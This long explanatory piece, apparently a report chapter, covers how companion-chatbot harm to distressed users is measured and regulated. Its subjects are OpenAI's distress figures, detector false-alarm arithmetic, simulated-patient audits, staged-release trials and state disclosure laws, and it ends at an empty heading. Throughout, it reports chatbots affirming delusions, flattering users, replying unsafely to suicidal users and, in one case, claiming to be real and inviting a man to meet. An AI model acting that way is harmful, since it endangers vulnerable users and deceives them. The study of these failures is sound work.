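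SB 243 covers companion chatbots, defined broadly enough that some general-purpose assistants may qualify. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. They must also describe their procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the data.

This will give the public a regular count related to suicide risk, but the count will be hard to interpret. If a company made 100,000 referrals one year and 150,000 the next, it might have more suicidal users, more users overall, or software that had become better at recognising distress. The law doesn't require the company to report how many people used the chatbot, how many of those it referred were minors, or what happened to them afterwards.

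## ChatGPT and distressed users: what a developer can count for itself

A chatbot developer holds its users' conversations, so it can count distressed users who never complain as well as those who do. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) used these conversations to estimate how many people show signs of serious distress in a given week.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
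|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% of them was about 1.2 million people. By comparison, the Human Line Project's form produced 185 usable accounts in about six months. The groups overlap, so we can't add the two counts.

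To make these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like, asked outside clinicians to review its definitions, and measured how often the signs appeared in real conversations. It warns that the figures may change significantly as its methods improve, and that later figures may not be comparable with these.

A weekly share is also easy to misread. If the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, the yearly share would be 0.15% of users, and if different people did each week, it would be 7.8%. The actual yearly share is presumably somewhere in between, but the post doesn't give it.

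More importantly, the figures measure distress, not harm. Many of the 1.2 million would have been suicidal without ChatGPT, and telling it may have helped some of them. The post also doesn't break the figures down by age, so the share among teenagers could be far above 0.15% without anyone outside the company knowing.

### Newer figures and other companies

OpenAI has since published aggregated data on how people use individual ChatGPT plans, which helps in estimating exposure. The data comes from its Signals project, described in *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). In October 2026, OpenAI put the number of ChatGPT users at 1.2 billion (*Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*). If those are weekly users and the 2025 share still holds, about 1.8 million of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning each week.

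The same month, OpenAI reported that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours straight (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). The average is reassuring, but we can't tell much from it about the heaviest users. Among a million teenage users, 2% would be 20,000.

Other companies have published fewer comparable figures. As of May 2026, Google had not released the share of Gemini users who have conversations about suicide, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* describes tests of how its chatbot, Claude, handles such conversations. For an earlier study of emotional use, Anthropic randomly sampled 4.5 million conversations from April 2025. It found that people typically sounded more positive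 as conversations about counselling, companionship and relationships went on, which it took as a sign that Claude wasn't reinforcing negative patterns.

That may be true for most users, but someone becoming manic would also sound more positive, as would someone whose chatbot had just agreed that he was a genius. Grandiose delusions were more common than persecutory ones in the Human Line accounts.

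*One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports on a survey-based study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for help with their mental health. The share was higher among users with severe psychological distress, at almost half.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a developer wants to find the individual users who are planning suicide. Its software has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of them, and a specificity of 99%, meaning it does not flag 99% of everyone else. The table shows the results for a million users, if 0.15% of them are planning suicide.

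| | Planning suicide | Not planning suicide | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| All users | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags are right, or about 12%. In general, if p is the share of users who are planning suicide,

share of flags that are right = sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

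When p is tiny, the share of flags that are right depends almost entirely on specificity. Raising specificity from 99% to about 99.87% would increase that share from 12% to 50%, while raising sensitivity to 100% would increase it only to 13%.

Across 800 million users, this detector would produce about 9 million flags a week, far too many for people to read. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group at OpenAI that couldn't keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review.

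The same errors can distort an estimate of how common distress is. The detector in the table would flag 1% of users even if nobody were suicidal. A detector with a specificity of 99.9% and a sensitivity of 90% could flag 0.15% of users when only 0.06% were suicidal. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote, comparing its task to testing for a rare disease, but it doesn't publish its error rates or explain how it allowed for false alarms.

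A second detector would raise the share of correct flags to 92% if it had the same error rates, examined only the flagged users, and made mistakes unrelated to the first one's. But the two together would miss 19% of suicidal users, instead of 10% with one. In practice both detectors would read the same words, so both could easily flag a novelist writing a suicide scene.

Knowing more about the person helps too. In a group where 5% were planning suicide, 83% of the original detector's flags would be correct. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) explain in *AI and Suicide Prevention* that earlier suicide attempts and self-harm are the most reliable signs of future risk, but that most AI systems have no access to this history. A worried relative might know it. Anthropic has separate procedures for concerns that reach it through user reports or referrals, and these are presumably much more likely to be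 real than flags from random conversations.

Correctly flagging a user as high-risk doesn't predict that the user will die by suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as estimating that three or four in every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. They also warn that someone labelled low-risk may act on suicidal thoughts he never expressed.

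The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the developer does with a flag. Showing a helpline number to a novelist flagged by mistake does almost no harm, so a detector may be good enough for that purpose even if only 12% of its flags are correct. Calling the police is much more serious, and some people in crisis avoid even helplines because they fear being held in hospital against their will.

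In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for under-18s that can notify parents in some high-risk situations. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the non-profit Common Sense Media, tested it with more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but no alerts arrived. OpenAI replied that linking accounts can take hours and that most of the tests had probably finished before the alerts were active. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations ever triggered an alert. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Reuters story, describes the exchange.

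Waiting for weeks of evidence before sending an alert would reduce false alarms, but the alert would come too late for a teenager who first mentions suicide on the night of an attempt.

### Are the replies getting safer?

A developer can also count how often its chatbot responds badly. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, had sharply reduced how often replies fell short of the company's guidelines. It checked both ordinary use and more than 1,000 deliberately difficult test conversations of each kind. The table compares the updated model with the version from that August. The last column is calculated from the share of replies that passed.

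| Type of conversation | Fall in bad replies, ordinary use | Replies that passed the hard tests, before and after | Fall in bad replies, hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27% to 92% | 89% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% to 91% | 61% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% to 97% | 94% |

The two methods roughly agree on suicide, but the hard tests show a much larger improvement for psychosis. The clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI found smaller gains, of 39% to 52%, although they compared the update with the older GPT-4o. They agreed with one another on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, so "bad reply" is a rough category.

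*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* combines figures like these with estimates of exposure to calculate how often chatbots reply unsafely to US users who seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Isaak Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the number of Americans using any chatbot each week grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week, and that chatbots replied unsafely in 60% of those conversations through July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

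| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| With an unsafe reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with an unsafe reply | 60% | 33% |

So the number of unsafe conversations rose by about two thirds while the rate fell by almost half.

Even the annual rate doesn't show most of the change. On these assumptions, 34 million users would have had about 51,000 relevant conversations a week in January 2024, about 31,000 of them unsafe. The weekly number of unsafe conversations would have climbed well past 100,000 in mid-2025, then fallen to about 29,000 by December 2025, out of about 365,000 relevant conversations. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a single period.

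The assumptions are shaky. The 60%, 20% and 8% are based on OpenAI's hard tests, and OpenAI says that error rates there don't represent ordinary use. The 0.15% comes from one company in one month, but Mengesha and colleagues applied it to every chatbot for two years. The figure is also a share of users, some of whom have several relevant conversations a week, and it covers only explicit signs of planning or intent.

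If the true failure rate was a tenth of the assumed rate in both years, there were 240,000 unsafe conversations in the first year and 400,000 in the second, but the rate still fell by almost half. The direction of the trend is therefore more believable than the totals, though it isn't certain. When the researchers allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the estimates of harm and 1.5 in those of exposure, 59% of their simulations showed growing exposure with a falling rate of harm, and 10% showed both exposure and the rate of harm rising. The remaining 32% were inconclusive.

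The estimate also pools users of all ages. Suppose teenagers had a tenth of the conversations in 2025 and their rate of unsafe replies had risen to 70%. The overall rate would still be 33% if everyone else's had fallen to 29%. This is plausible because chatbots that play characters are popular with teenagers and tend to agree with them, while the calculated improvement comes entirely from ChatGPT. Mengesha and colleagues note the problem and suggest separate analyses for teenagers and for character platforms.

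OpenAI's statement about users with suicidal thoughts made the company look less safe in incident data than if it had published nothing. Mengesha and colleagues found 2 matching incidents in one news-based database for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of cases within those incidents rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Most of that increase came from two entries, one of which was OpenAI's statement.

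### Audits with simulated patients

Developers can look for weaknesses in how a chatbot treats a particular group before real users get hurt. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play a vulnerable user and talk to the chatbot under test. Another model then scored the chatbot's behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

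Psychiatrists helped write profiles for five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment. The researchers paired each vulnerability with each of six things the user might want, such as agreement with a false belief, help with a risky plan or a close bond with the chatbot. Each of the 30 resulting users talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges.

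The chatbots behaved worst with users who had psychosis or mania and best with those who had OCD. But users with OCD also got riskier replies if they wanted help with a risky plan or were becoming dependent on the chatbot, so a diagnosis alone didn't predict the danger. Scores were significantly lower when the researchers simulated healthy adults with the same six aims, so a test that used only healthy people would have missed much of the problem.

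Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Claude models had also played the users and done the scoring, so the researchers repeated the audit of Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Its average rose to 1.9, which would still have been the best score but is a reminder of how much depends on who plays the patient and who judges. (Newer models have since replaced all nine.)

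The automated scores had a correlation of 0.49 with those of individual clinicians, and the clinicians' scores had a correlation of 0.41 with each other, neither of which is high. The simulated users had instructions to provoke a failure, so the audit shows what can go wrong and for whom, but not how often. Its profiles varied by illness and aim rather than by age, so it can't compare teenagers with adults. The researchers tested the underlying models without the memory and extra safety features of the consumer products.

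Scores got worse as conversations went on, most steeply for mania and psychosis. The simulated user's continued pushing may explain part of this. To test whether a bad reply made later ones worse, the researchers went back to the first reply that scored 7 or more, replaced it with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's next five replies scored about 0.4 points lower on average than in the original version. The improvement was small, but it came from changing a single message and showed no clear sign of fading.

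### Judging the whole conversation

Hamilton Morrin and colleagues argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that evaluators should judge whole conversations instead of single replies. Many safety tests score one reply to one message, and even the longer ones usually stop after about five exchanges, although harmful spirals can run to hundreds.

A longer conversation gives a chatbot more chances to reply badly. If 99% of its replies are acceptable and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one bad reply is about 5% in five replies and 95% in 300. Real mistakes aren't independent, because once a chatbot has agreed with a delusion, that agreement is part of the text it bases its next reply on. The bad replies are therefore likely to be concentrated in a few conversations, which is worse for the people having them.

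OpenAI has tested its models in conversations of up to 40 exchanges about suicide and self-harm. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer acceptable replies as conversations got longer. This decline was much smaller in the October version. Two models with the same average score over a whole test could still differ in this way.

Morrin and colleagues want evaluators to report when the first warning sign appears, whether the chatbot challenges a strange belief or confirms it, and whether it keeps offering help after its first offer. They also want evidence on how a chatbot should end a dangerous conversation. Many chatbots refuse to continue, but psychotherapy patients tend to do worse when treatment ends abruptly, so a refusal that passes a safety test may not be good for the user.

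### What the logs leave out

Even a complete set of conversations leaves out most of what matters to the user. If someone who writes about suicide stops logging in, she may have recovered, switched to another chatbot or died. Morrin and colleagues point out that two people can write similar messages in very different states of mind, and that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say least. They propose asking users to donate their conversations and let researchers link them to health records, including records of hospital admissions and self-harm.

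Logs are also poor evidence of cause. If heavy users are lonelier than light users, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or they may have turned to it because they were already lonely.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tried to separate these explanations in a randomised trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They asked participants about loneliness, time spent with other people and emotional dependence on the chatbot.

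People who used ChatGPT more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, whichever version they had. But participants chose how much to use it, so this finding has the same weakness as the logs. The voice versions seemed to help with loneliness and dependence at first, compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users.

At the end of the four-week trial, participants with a stronger tendency to become emotionally attached were lonelier, and women socialised slightly less than men. Participants who trusted the chatbot more became more dependent on it. These comparisons were exploratory. Because every participant used a chatbot, the trial can't show whether any of these groups would have been better off without one.

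It was also far too small to study people in crisis. If 0.15% of participants showed signs of suicidal planning in a given week, that would be one or two people.

### Turning a release into an experiment

A developer can run a much larger trial. Companies often release a new model to a small share of users first. If they choose those users at random, the release becomes a randomised trial of the new model against the old one.

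To look for harm in a vulnerable group, the developer would identify its members from messages sent before the release, then compare those who got the new model with those who kept the old one.

Suppose 0.07% of 800 million users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in the week before a release, and 5% of them, or 28,000, got the new model. Suppose also that 20% of those on the old model showed the same signs again a month later. The developer would then have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to about 20.7% on the new model, a change so small that few drug trials could detect it in such a narrow group.

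The detector doesn't have to be very accurate. In the invented example at the start, where the product doubled the vulnerable users' risk, the relative risk over all users was only 1.002. If just 12% of the people in a flagged group were really vulnerable, the group's crisis rate would rise from 0.33% to 0.55%, a relative risk of about 1.7. So a detector that is wrong far too often to justify contacting a user's parents could still reveal that a model was harming a group.

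Choosing what to measure is harder. A warmer model might encourage people to talk about suicidal thoughts they already had, which would raise recorded distress even if the model did no harm. Recorded distress could also fall because a colder model drove distressed users to another chatbot. There was a similar doubt about the antidepressant trials. It would help to survey a random sample of both groups, including people who had stopped using the chatbot, and to check the health records of those who agreed to share them.

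The comparison also has to last long enough. OpenAI's flattering update did well with the small group of users who tried it before release, but their ratings couldn't show what a month of flattery does to someone with a growing delusion. A longer trial leaves more people exposed to a model that may be harming them, so the developer should decide beforehand when to stop. It could check the results continuously with the betting test used on the vaccine reports, although the test would need adapting to compare two models.

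Randomising would also help test some claims that companies already make. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI reported in October 2026 that nearly half of teenagers' conversations with a break reminder paused or ended within five minutes, and presented this as evidence that its measures were working. But some of those conversations would have paused or ended in that time without a reminder. OpenAI could estimate how many by withholding the reminder from a random tenth of the conversations that would normally get one.

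People can reasonably object to experimenting on users who may be psychotic, especially without asking them. But giving an untested model to everybody exposes the same users to the same risk, with no comparison group to reveal the harm.

### The cost in privacy

To compare groups, a developer usually has to infer who belongs to them. OpenAI began estimating users' ages on its consumer plans in January 2026, as its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* reports that the system uses clues such as when people log on, how long the account has existed and the age given at sign-up. Anyone whose estimated or stated age is under 18 now gets the teenage version of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Companies that close their chatbots to minors also have to work out which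 users are under age.

Minors are much more common than suicidal users, so false alarms are less of a problem. If 10% of users are minors and the software catches 90% of them while mislabelling 5% of adults, two thirds of the people it labels as minors really are. With 1.2 billion users, the other third would still be 54 million adults.

An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager may have to give up more privacy to correct the error. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some users may have to submit an official ID or a selfie video to an outside company. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the age estimate can also change over time, so an account treated as an adult's for years may move to the teenage version.

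Estimated ages can also distort research. For example, if the software treats late-night use as a sign of youth, the accounts it labels as teenagers' will show a lot of late-night use, regardless of how often teenagers actually use ChatGPT at night.

Inferring an illness is more intrusive than inferring an age. Few people would mind if a stranger learned they were over 18, but a record that someone is probably psychotic could seriously harm them if it leaked or came out in a divorce case. Someone who wants to prove the label wrong also has no equivalent of an ID check. If users learned that the company kept such records, some might stop confiding in the chatbot, and the users with the most to hide might also need the most help.

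A developer can learn some things without labelling anyone. Anthropic used a tool called Clio to study emotional conversations. Clio has an AI model summarise each conversation without identifying details, then groups similar summaries. Staff see descriptions of the groups and their sizes, not the conversations. Clio leaves out groups that are too small, because a description of three people's conversations might identify them.

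That last safeguard makes rare harms harder to find. In a sample of 4.5 million conversations, a problem that affected one in a million would appear four or five times, and Clio would probably drop it. Clio also groups separate conversations rather than following a person from week to week, although delusions and dependence tend to develop over weeks. It is therefore better at finding common patterns that nobody had thought to look for than at measuring harm in a small group.

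Anthropic has also let outside researchers study its users' conversations without reading them. In a 2026 pilot, partners including the AI evaluator METR received aggregated results from conversations held in April and May. Anthropic chose dates before and after a model release so that METR could compare how people used the company's coding tool. Researchers could study distress the same way, although a before-and-after comparison is weaker than a randomized one. Anthropic's staff reviewed every result before sharing it, which protects users but also lets the company control what outsiders see.

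Once the comparison in a staged release is finished, the developer no longer needs to know which users are vulnerable. It could keep the labels identifying them away from the staff who handle accounts, publish only totals, and delete the labels afterwards. Users would have to trust that the company had done this, unless an outside auditor checked.

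## Reminders that a chatbot is not human

To protect vulnerable users of companion chatbots, American lawmakers have relied most often on reminders that the chatbot is an AI and not a person. By September 2026, twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots, all of which require some form of disclosure. The idea is that people will become less attached to a chatbot if they remember it is a machine. Two researchers argue that a reminder could instead make lonely people feel lonelier. In experiments, a simple notice seems to do little for the average user, but there is much less evidence about people in distress.

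### What the laws require

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires companies to tell users clearly that they are not communicating with a human. Companies must show this notice at the start of a conversation, though they needn't show the opening notice more than once a day. If the conversation continues, they must repeat it at least every three hours. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) also requires companies to look for signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users who show them to a crisis service.

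California's SB 243 followed on 1 January 2026, as Tech.co's *Landmark California Bill Is First in Nation to Regulate AI Chatbots* reports. An earlier version would have required a reminder for every user at the start and every three hours, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The final text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires a notice for adults only if a "reasonable person" would otherwise think the chatbot was human. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) points out that the law doesn't explain how to apply this test.

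| | New York, all users | California, adults | California, known minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| First notice | At the start, at least once a day | Only if a reasonable person would be misled | Always |
| Repeat notice | At least every three hours | None | At least every three hours, with a reminder to take a break |
| User mentions suicide | Referral to a crisis service | Referral to a crisis service | Referral to a crisis service |
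| Enforcement | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day | Injured users can sue for $1,000 or more per violation | Injured users can sue for $1,000 or more per violation |

Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* is the source for the New York penalties and reports that the fines go to a suicide prevention fund.

Few people may ever see the three-hour reminder. OpenAI reports that fewer than 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for that long without a break, although sessions on companion apps may be longer. Session length may also be the wrong measure. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that how often people use a chatbot is a better sign of dependence than how long each session lasts. A New Yorker who opened a companion app 20 times a day for ten minutes each time would spend over three hours on it, but the company might have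 to show him only one notice.

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares all twelve laws. Hawaii's is also in force. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. Some states require a notice only at the start, while others require it to be repeated or kept on the screen, and several are stricter when the user is a minor. Washington goes furthest by also requiring companies to prevent a chatbot from claiming to be human to any user, which several other states forbid only with minors.

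All twelve laws require companies to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon also expect companies to do more for someone who shows repeated or severe signs of crisis. Most of the laws apply to chatbots that seem human and keep up a relationship over time, but five states include any bot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions for uses such as customer service.

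### How a reminder could make things worse

In February 2026, Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, published an opinion paper on these laws in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They connected findings from other research rather than running a trial, and some of the connections are much better supported than others.

Researchers who say that reminding people they're talking to a chatbot could be harmful begin with the point that most users already know it isn't human. They cite several studies of people who knew this and became strongly attached anyway, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*.

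In one experiment, students came to feel less close to a conversation partner when they thought it was an AI. For *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had 334 German students exchange answers to increasingly personal questions with a partner for about 15 minutes. The partners' answers had been written in advance, half by people and half by an AI. The researchers told some students that their partner was human and others that it was an AI, regardless of who had written the answers. Closeness rose by about 1.0 point on the study's scale among students who thought they were talking to an AI, compared with 1.2 among the rest.

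Knowing that the partner was an AI weakened the bond but didn't prevent it. Students who believed their partner was an AI ended up at 3.72 on the scale, against 4.17 for the others, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. That gives the lawmakers some support. However, a label that corrects a false belief is different from a reminder of something the user already knows.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo next argue that reminders could deepen attachment. People confide in chatbots partly because a machine won't judge them or gossip about them at school, and confiding in someone tends to make us feel closer to them. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) makes the same connection in its review of earlier research. If a reminder makes the machine seem like a safer confidant, users may tell it more and become more attached. They may also reveal secrets that lack the legal protection of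 a conversation with a doctor or lawyer, as WUWM (2026) reports.

This step is an inference, and Kleinert and colleagues' results don't fit it well. Students who thought they were talking to an AI wrote answers that were about 8% shorter and no more personal. Students who revealed more about themselves also didn't feel significantly closer to their partner. How much the partner revealed mattered more. However, 15 minutes with a stranger gives people little time to confide anything they would hide from their friends, and the study excluded people with mental health problems.

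The two steps also conflict somewhat. If users already know that the chatbot is a machine, a reminder gives them no new reason to trust it with a secret. The reminder could affect them only by making them think about a fact they normally ignore.

A reminder that a chatbot isn't human could sadden someone who already knows it, just as a letter addressed to his dead wife can upset a widower. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo refer to research on a "bittersweet paradox", in which people take comfort from a chatbot and are sad that it isn't human. One companion user in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) wrote, "I feel really sad that I'm venting to an AI", because it felt as if they had nobody else. This user had the painful thought without a legally required notice. Such accounts make it plausible that a reminder could hurt, but they don't show that it would bring on the thought more often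 or make it last longer.

The most serious claim is that a reminder could contribute to a suicide, which Campos-Castillo suggests could happen if a user who hears that the chatbot can't be reached in this reality wants to leave this reality. One young person who died by suicide had written of wanting to join a chatbot in its reality. In the interview *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), she adds that two teenagers who died had repeatedly written "I will shift" in their notebooks, a phrase from an online community that hopes to move to alternate realities. She accepts that earlier distress may have led to both the chatbot use and the wish to shift. These cases show that some users have this wish, but not that a reminder prompted it.

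If the antidepressant warning did harm, it was probably by putting people off treatment. A reminder that a chatbot is not human could do harm without putting anyone off, because a lonely user might keep talking to the chatbot and feel worse about it. A company that checked only whether people stopped using its product would miss this harm.

### Testing labels on a flattering chatbot

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested a notice very close to the ones these laws require. Their analysis included 2,610 adults, recruited online, who had been through a dispute with someone. Each participant discussed the dispute for eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to treat the participant's behaviour as reasonable and justified.

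A quarter of the participants saw no label. The others saw one of three banners above the chat throughout the conversation. The plainest was "This chatbot is AI, not human." Another warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the strongest added that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being. The table shows how results with each banner differed from results with no label, in standard deviations.

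| Banner | Moral trust in the chatbot | Likelihood of using it again | Belief in having been right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI, not human" | Less than 0.08 either way | Less than 0.08 either way | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| May agree when you are wrong | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| The same, plus harm to relationships | −0.16 | −0.11 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

The two stronger banners each had statistically significant effects on both trust and further use, and no other effects were significant. These banners made people a little warier of the chatbot, but participants remained about as sure that they had been in the right. The plain notice had no detectable effect, as Laestadius and Campos-Castillo would expect, since participants presumably knew they were talking to a chatbot.

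Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, a feeling that none of the banners reduced. People may also accept that a warning applies to others but doubt that it applies to them.

The results are good evidence that a plain banner does little for the average adult, but much weaker evidence that it is harmless to lonely people, because the researchers didn't report results for lonely or distressed participants separately. If a tenth of the participants were very lonely, and the plain banner made them feel worse by half a standard deviation but didn't affect anyone else, the average would move by only 0.05 standard deviations. An experiment of this size couldn't distinguish that from chance. Even a separate analysis would have had only about 65 lonely people in each group, barely enough to reliably detect an effect as large as half a standard deviation.

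Learning anything about suicidal users would be even harder, because at the weekly rate OpenAI found on ChatGPT, only about four participants would have been planning suicide. Ibrahim and colleagues also asked about a single dispute after a short conversation, so they couldn't measure attachment that takes months to form.

### Warnings about mistakes

Many chatbots also carry a general warning that they can make mistakes. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments on how people deal with chatbot errors and concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they considered.

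One of these experiments, *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, then showed them advice attributed to ChatGPT that disagreed with their diagnosis. Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without a warning and 15.9% of the time with one.

The trial is less conclusive than its title suggests. The 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the warning could have more than halved the odds of changing a diagnosis or more than doubled them. The students rarely followed ChatGPT's advice even without a warning, so the warning could not have made them much more cautious.

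Another experiment in the review tested a permanent disclaimer and two other measures with 400 participants. All three reduced excessive reliance on the AI in at least some conditions, but generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad. The equivalent for a vulnerable user would be to trust the chatbot less both when it endorses a delusion and when it suggests calling a friend.

Blanchard and colleagues consider specific warnings more promising. In one study, people caught more of an AI's errors when the researchers told them where it tended to fail. But Ibrahim and colleagues' banner about agreement was also fairly specific, and it didn't change people's minds about their disputes. Warnings may help people more with checking facts than with resisting compliments.

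While states were starting to require notices, companies were dropping some they had used voluntarily. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, asking each question three times. They checked whether each answer explicitly said that the model wasn't a medical professional or couldn't replace one. The share of answers that did fell from 26.3% for the one 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models. The 2022 model had included such a statement in 80.7% of its answers to mental health questions.

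The paper didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so answers may have lost their disclaimers without becoming less careful. For questions about medical images, it reports that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 19.6% to 1.05%, but its own figures for the four 2025 models average about 10%, because Google's Gemini still often included one.

*AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors* reports MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn's view that removing disclaimers may be a way to win users' trust and increase use. Models that read images more accurately also tended to include fewer disclaimers, so companies may simply have thought disclaimers were less necessary. If general warnings have as little effect as the experiments suggest, dropping them may not have hurt many people. But their removal suggests that companies may not keep a warning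 unless the law requires it.

### Why remind people at all?

One argument for disclosure is that people deciding whether to confide in a chatbot are entitled to know whether they are talking to a person, just as patients are entitled to know what is in a tablet, even if knowing doesn't change their behaviour. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. But one clear notice at the start is enough for an informed choice, so reminders every few hours need some other justification.

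One possible justification for these reminders is that some users believe the chatbot is human, or come to believe it during a long conversation. *AI chatbots are emotionally deceptive by design* (Luria, 2025) mentions a cognitively impaired man who died after falling on his way to meet a chatbot. It had told him that it was real and invited him to an apartment in New York. People like him are probably rare in online experiments, and correcting even a few such beliefs could have a large benefit.

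However, a notice would have had to compete with the chatbot's own claim to be real. Washington's ban on such claims addresses the problem more directly.

Other users know that they are talking to a machine but believe it is conscious. Reinecke, writing on an Oxford University blog, recalls Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. Lemoine didn't think it was human, so a notice that a chatbot is "not human" wouldn't contradict his belief. It also wouldn't contradict a delusion that the user has awakened a new form of life. Delusions also typically survive contrary evidence, so even a better-worded notice might help only someone who was still unsure.

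A trial of the companion chatbot Replika suggests that how human a chatbot seems to people is related to how much it affects them. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers randomly assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games for three weeks. Replika had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). But people who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who did reported larger effects on their interactions with other people. The researchers didn't randomly assign how human the chatbot seemed, so the trial doesn't show that making it seem less human would reduce those effects. It also doesn't show that the effects were bad.

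Besides informing users, reminders can interrupt them. The New York lawmaker Alex Bores said in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025) that people know a companion is an AI but start to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts a growing emotional attachment. This answers the objection that users already know they are talking to an AI, because the interruption could work even if the information didn't. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this idea because their banner stayed on the screen throughout, and OpenAI's figures on break reminders don't test it because there was no comparison group.

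### When to remind people, and what to add

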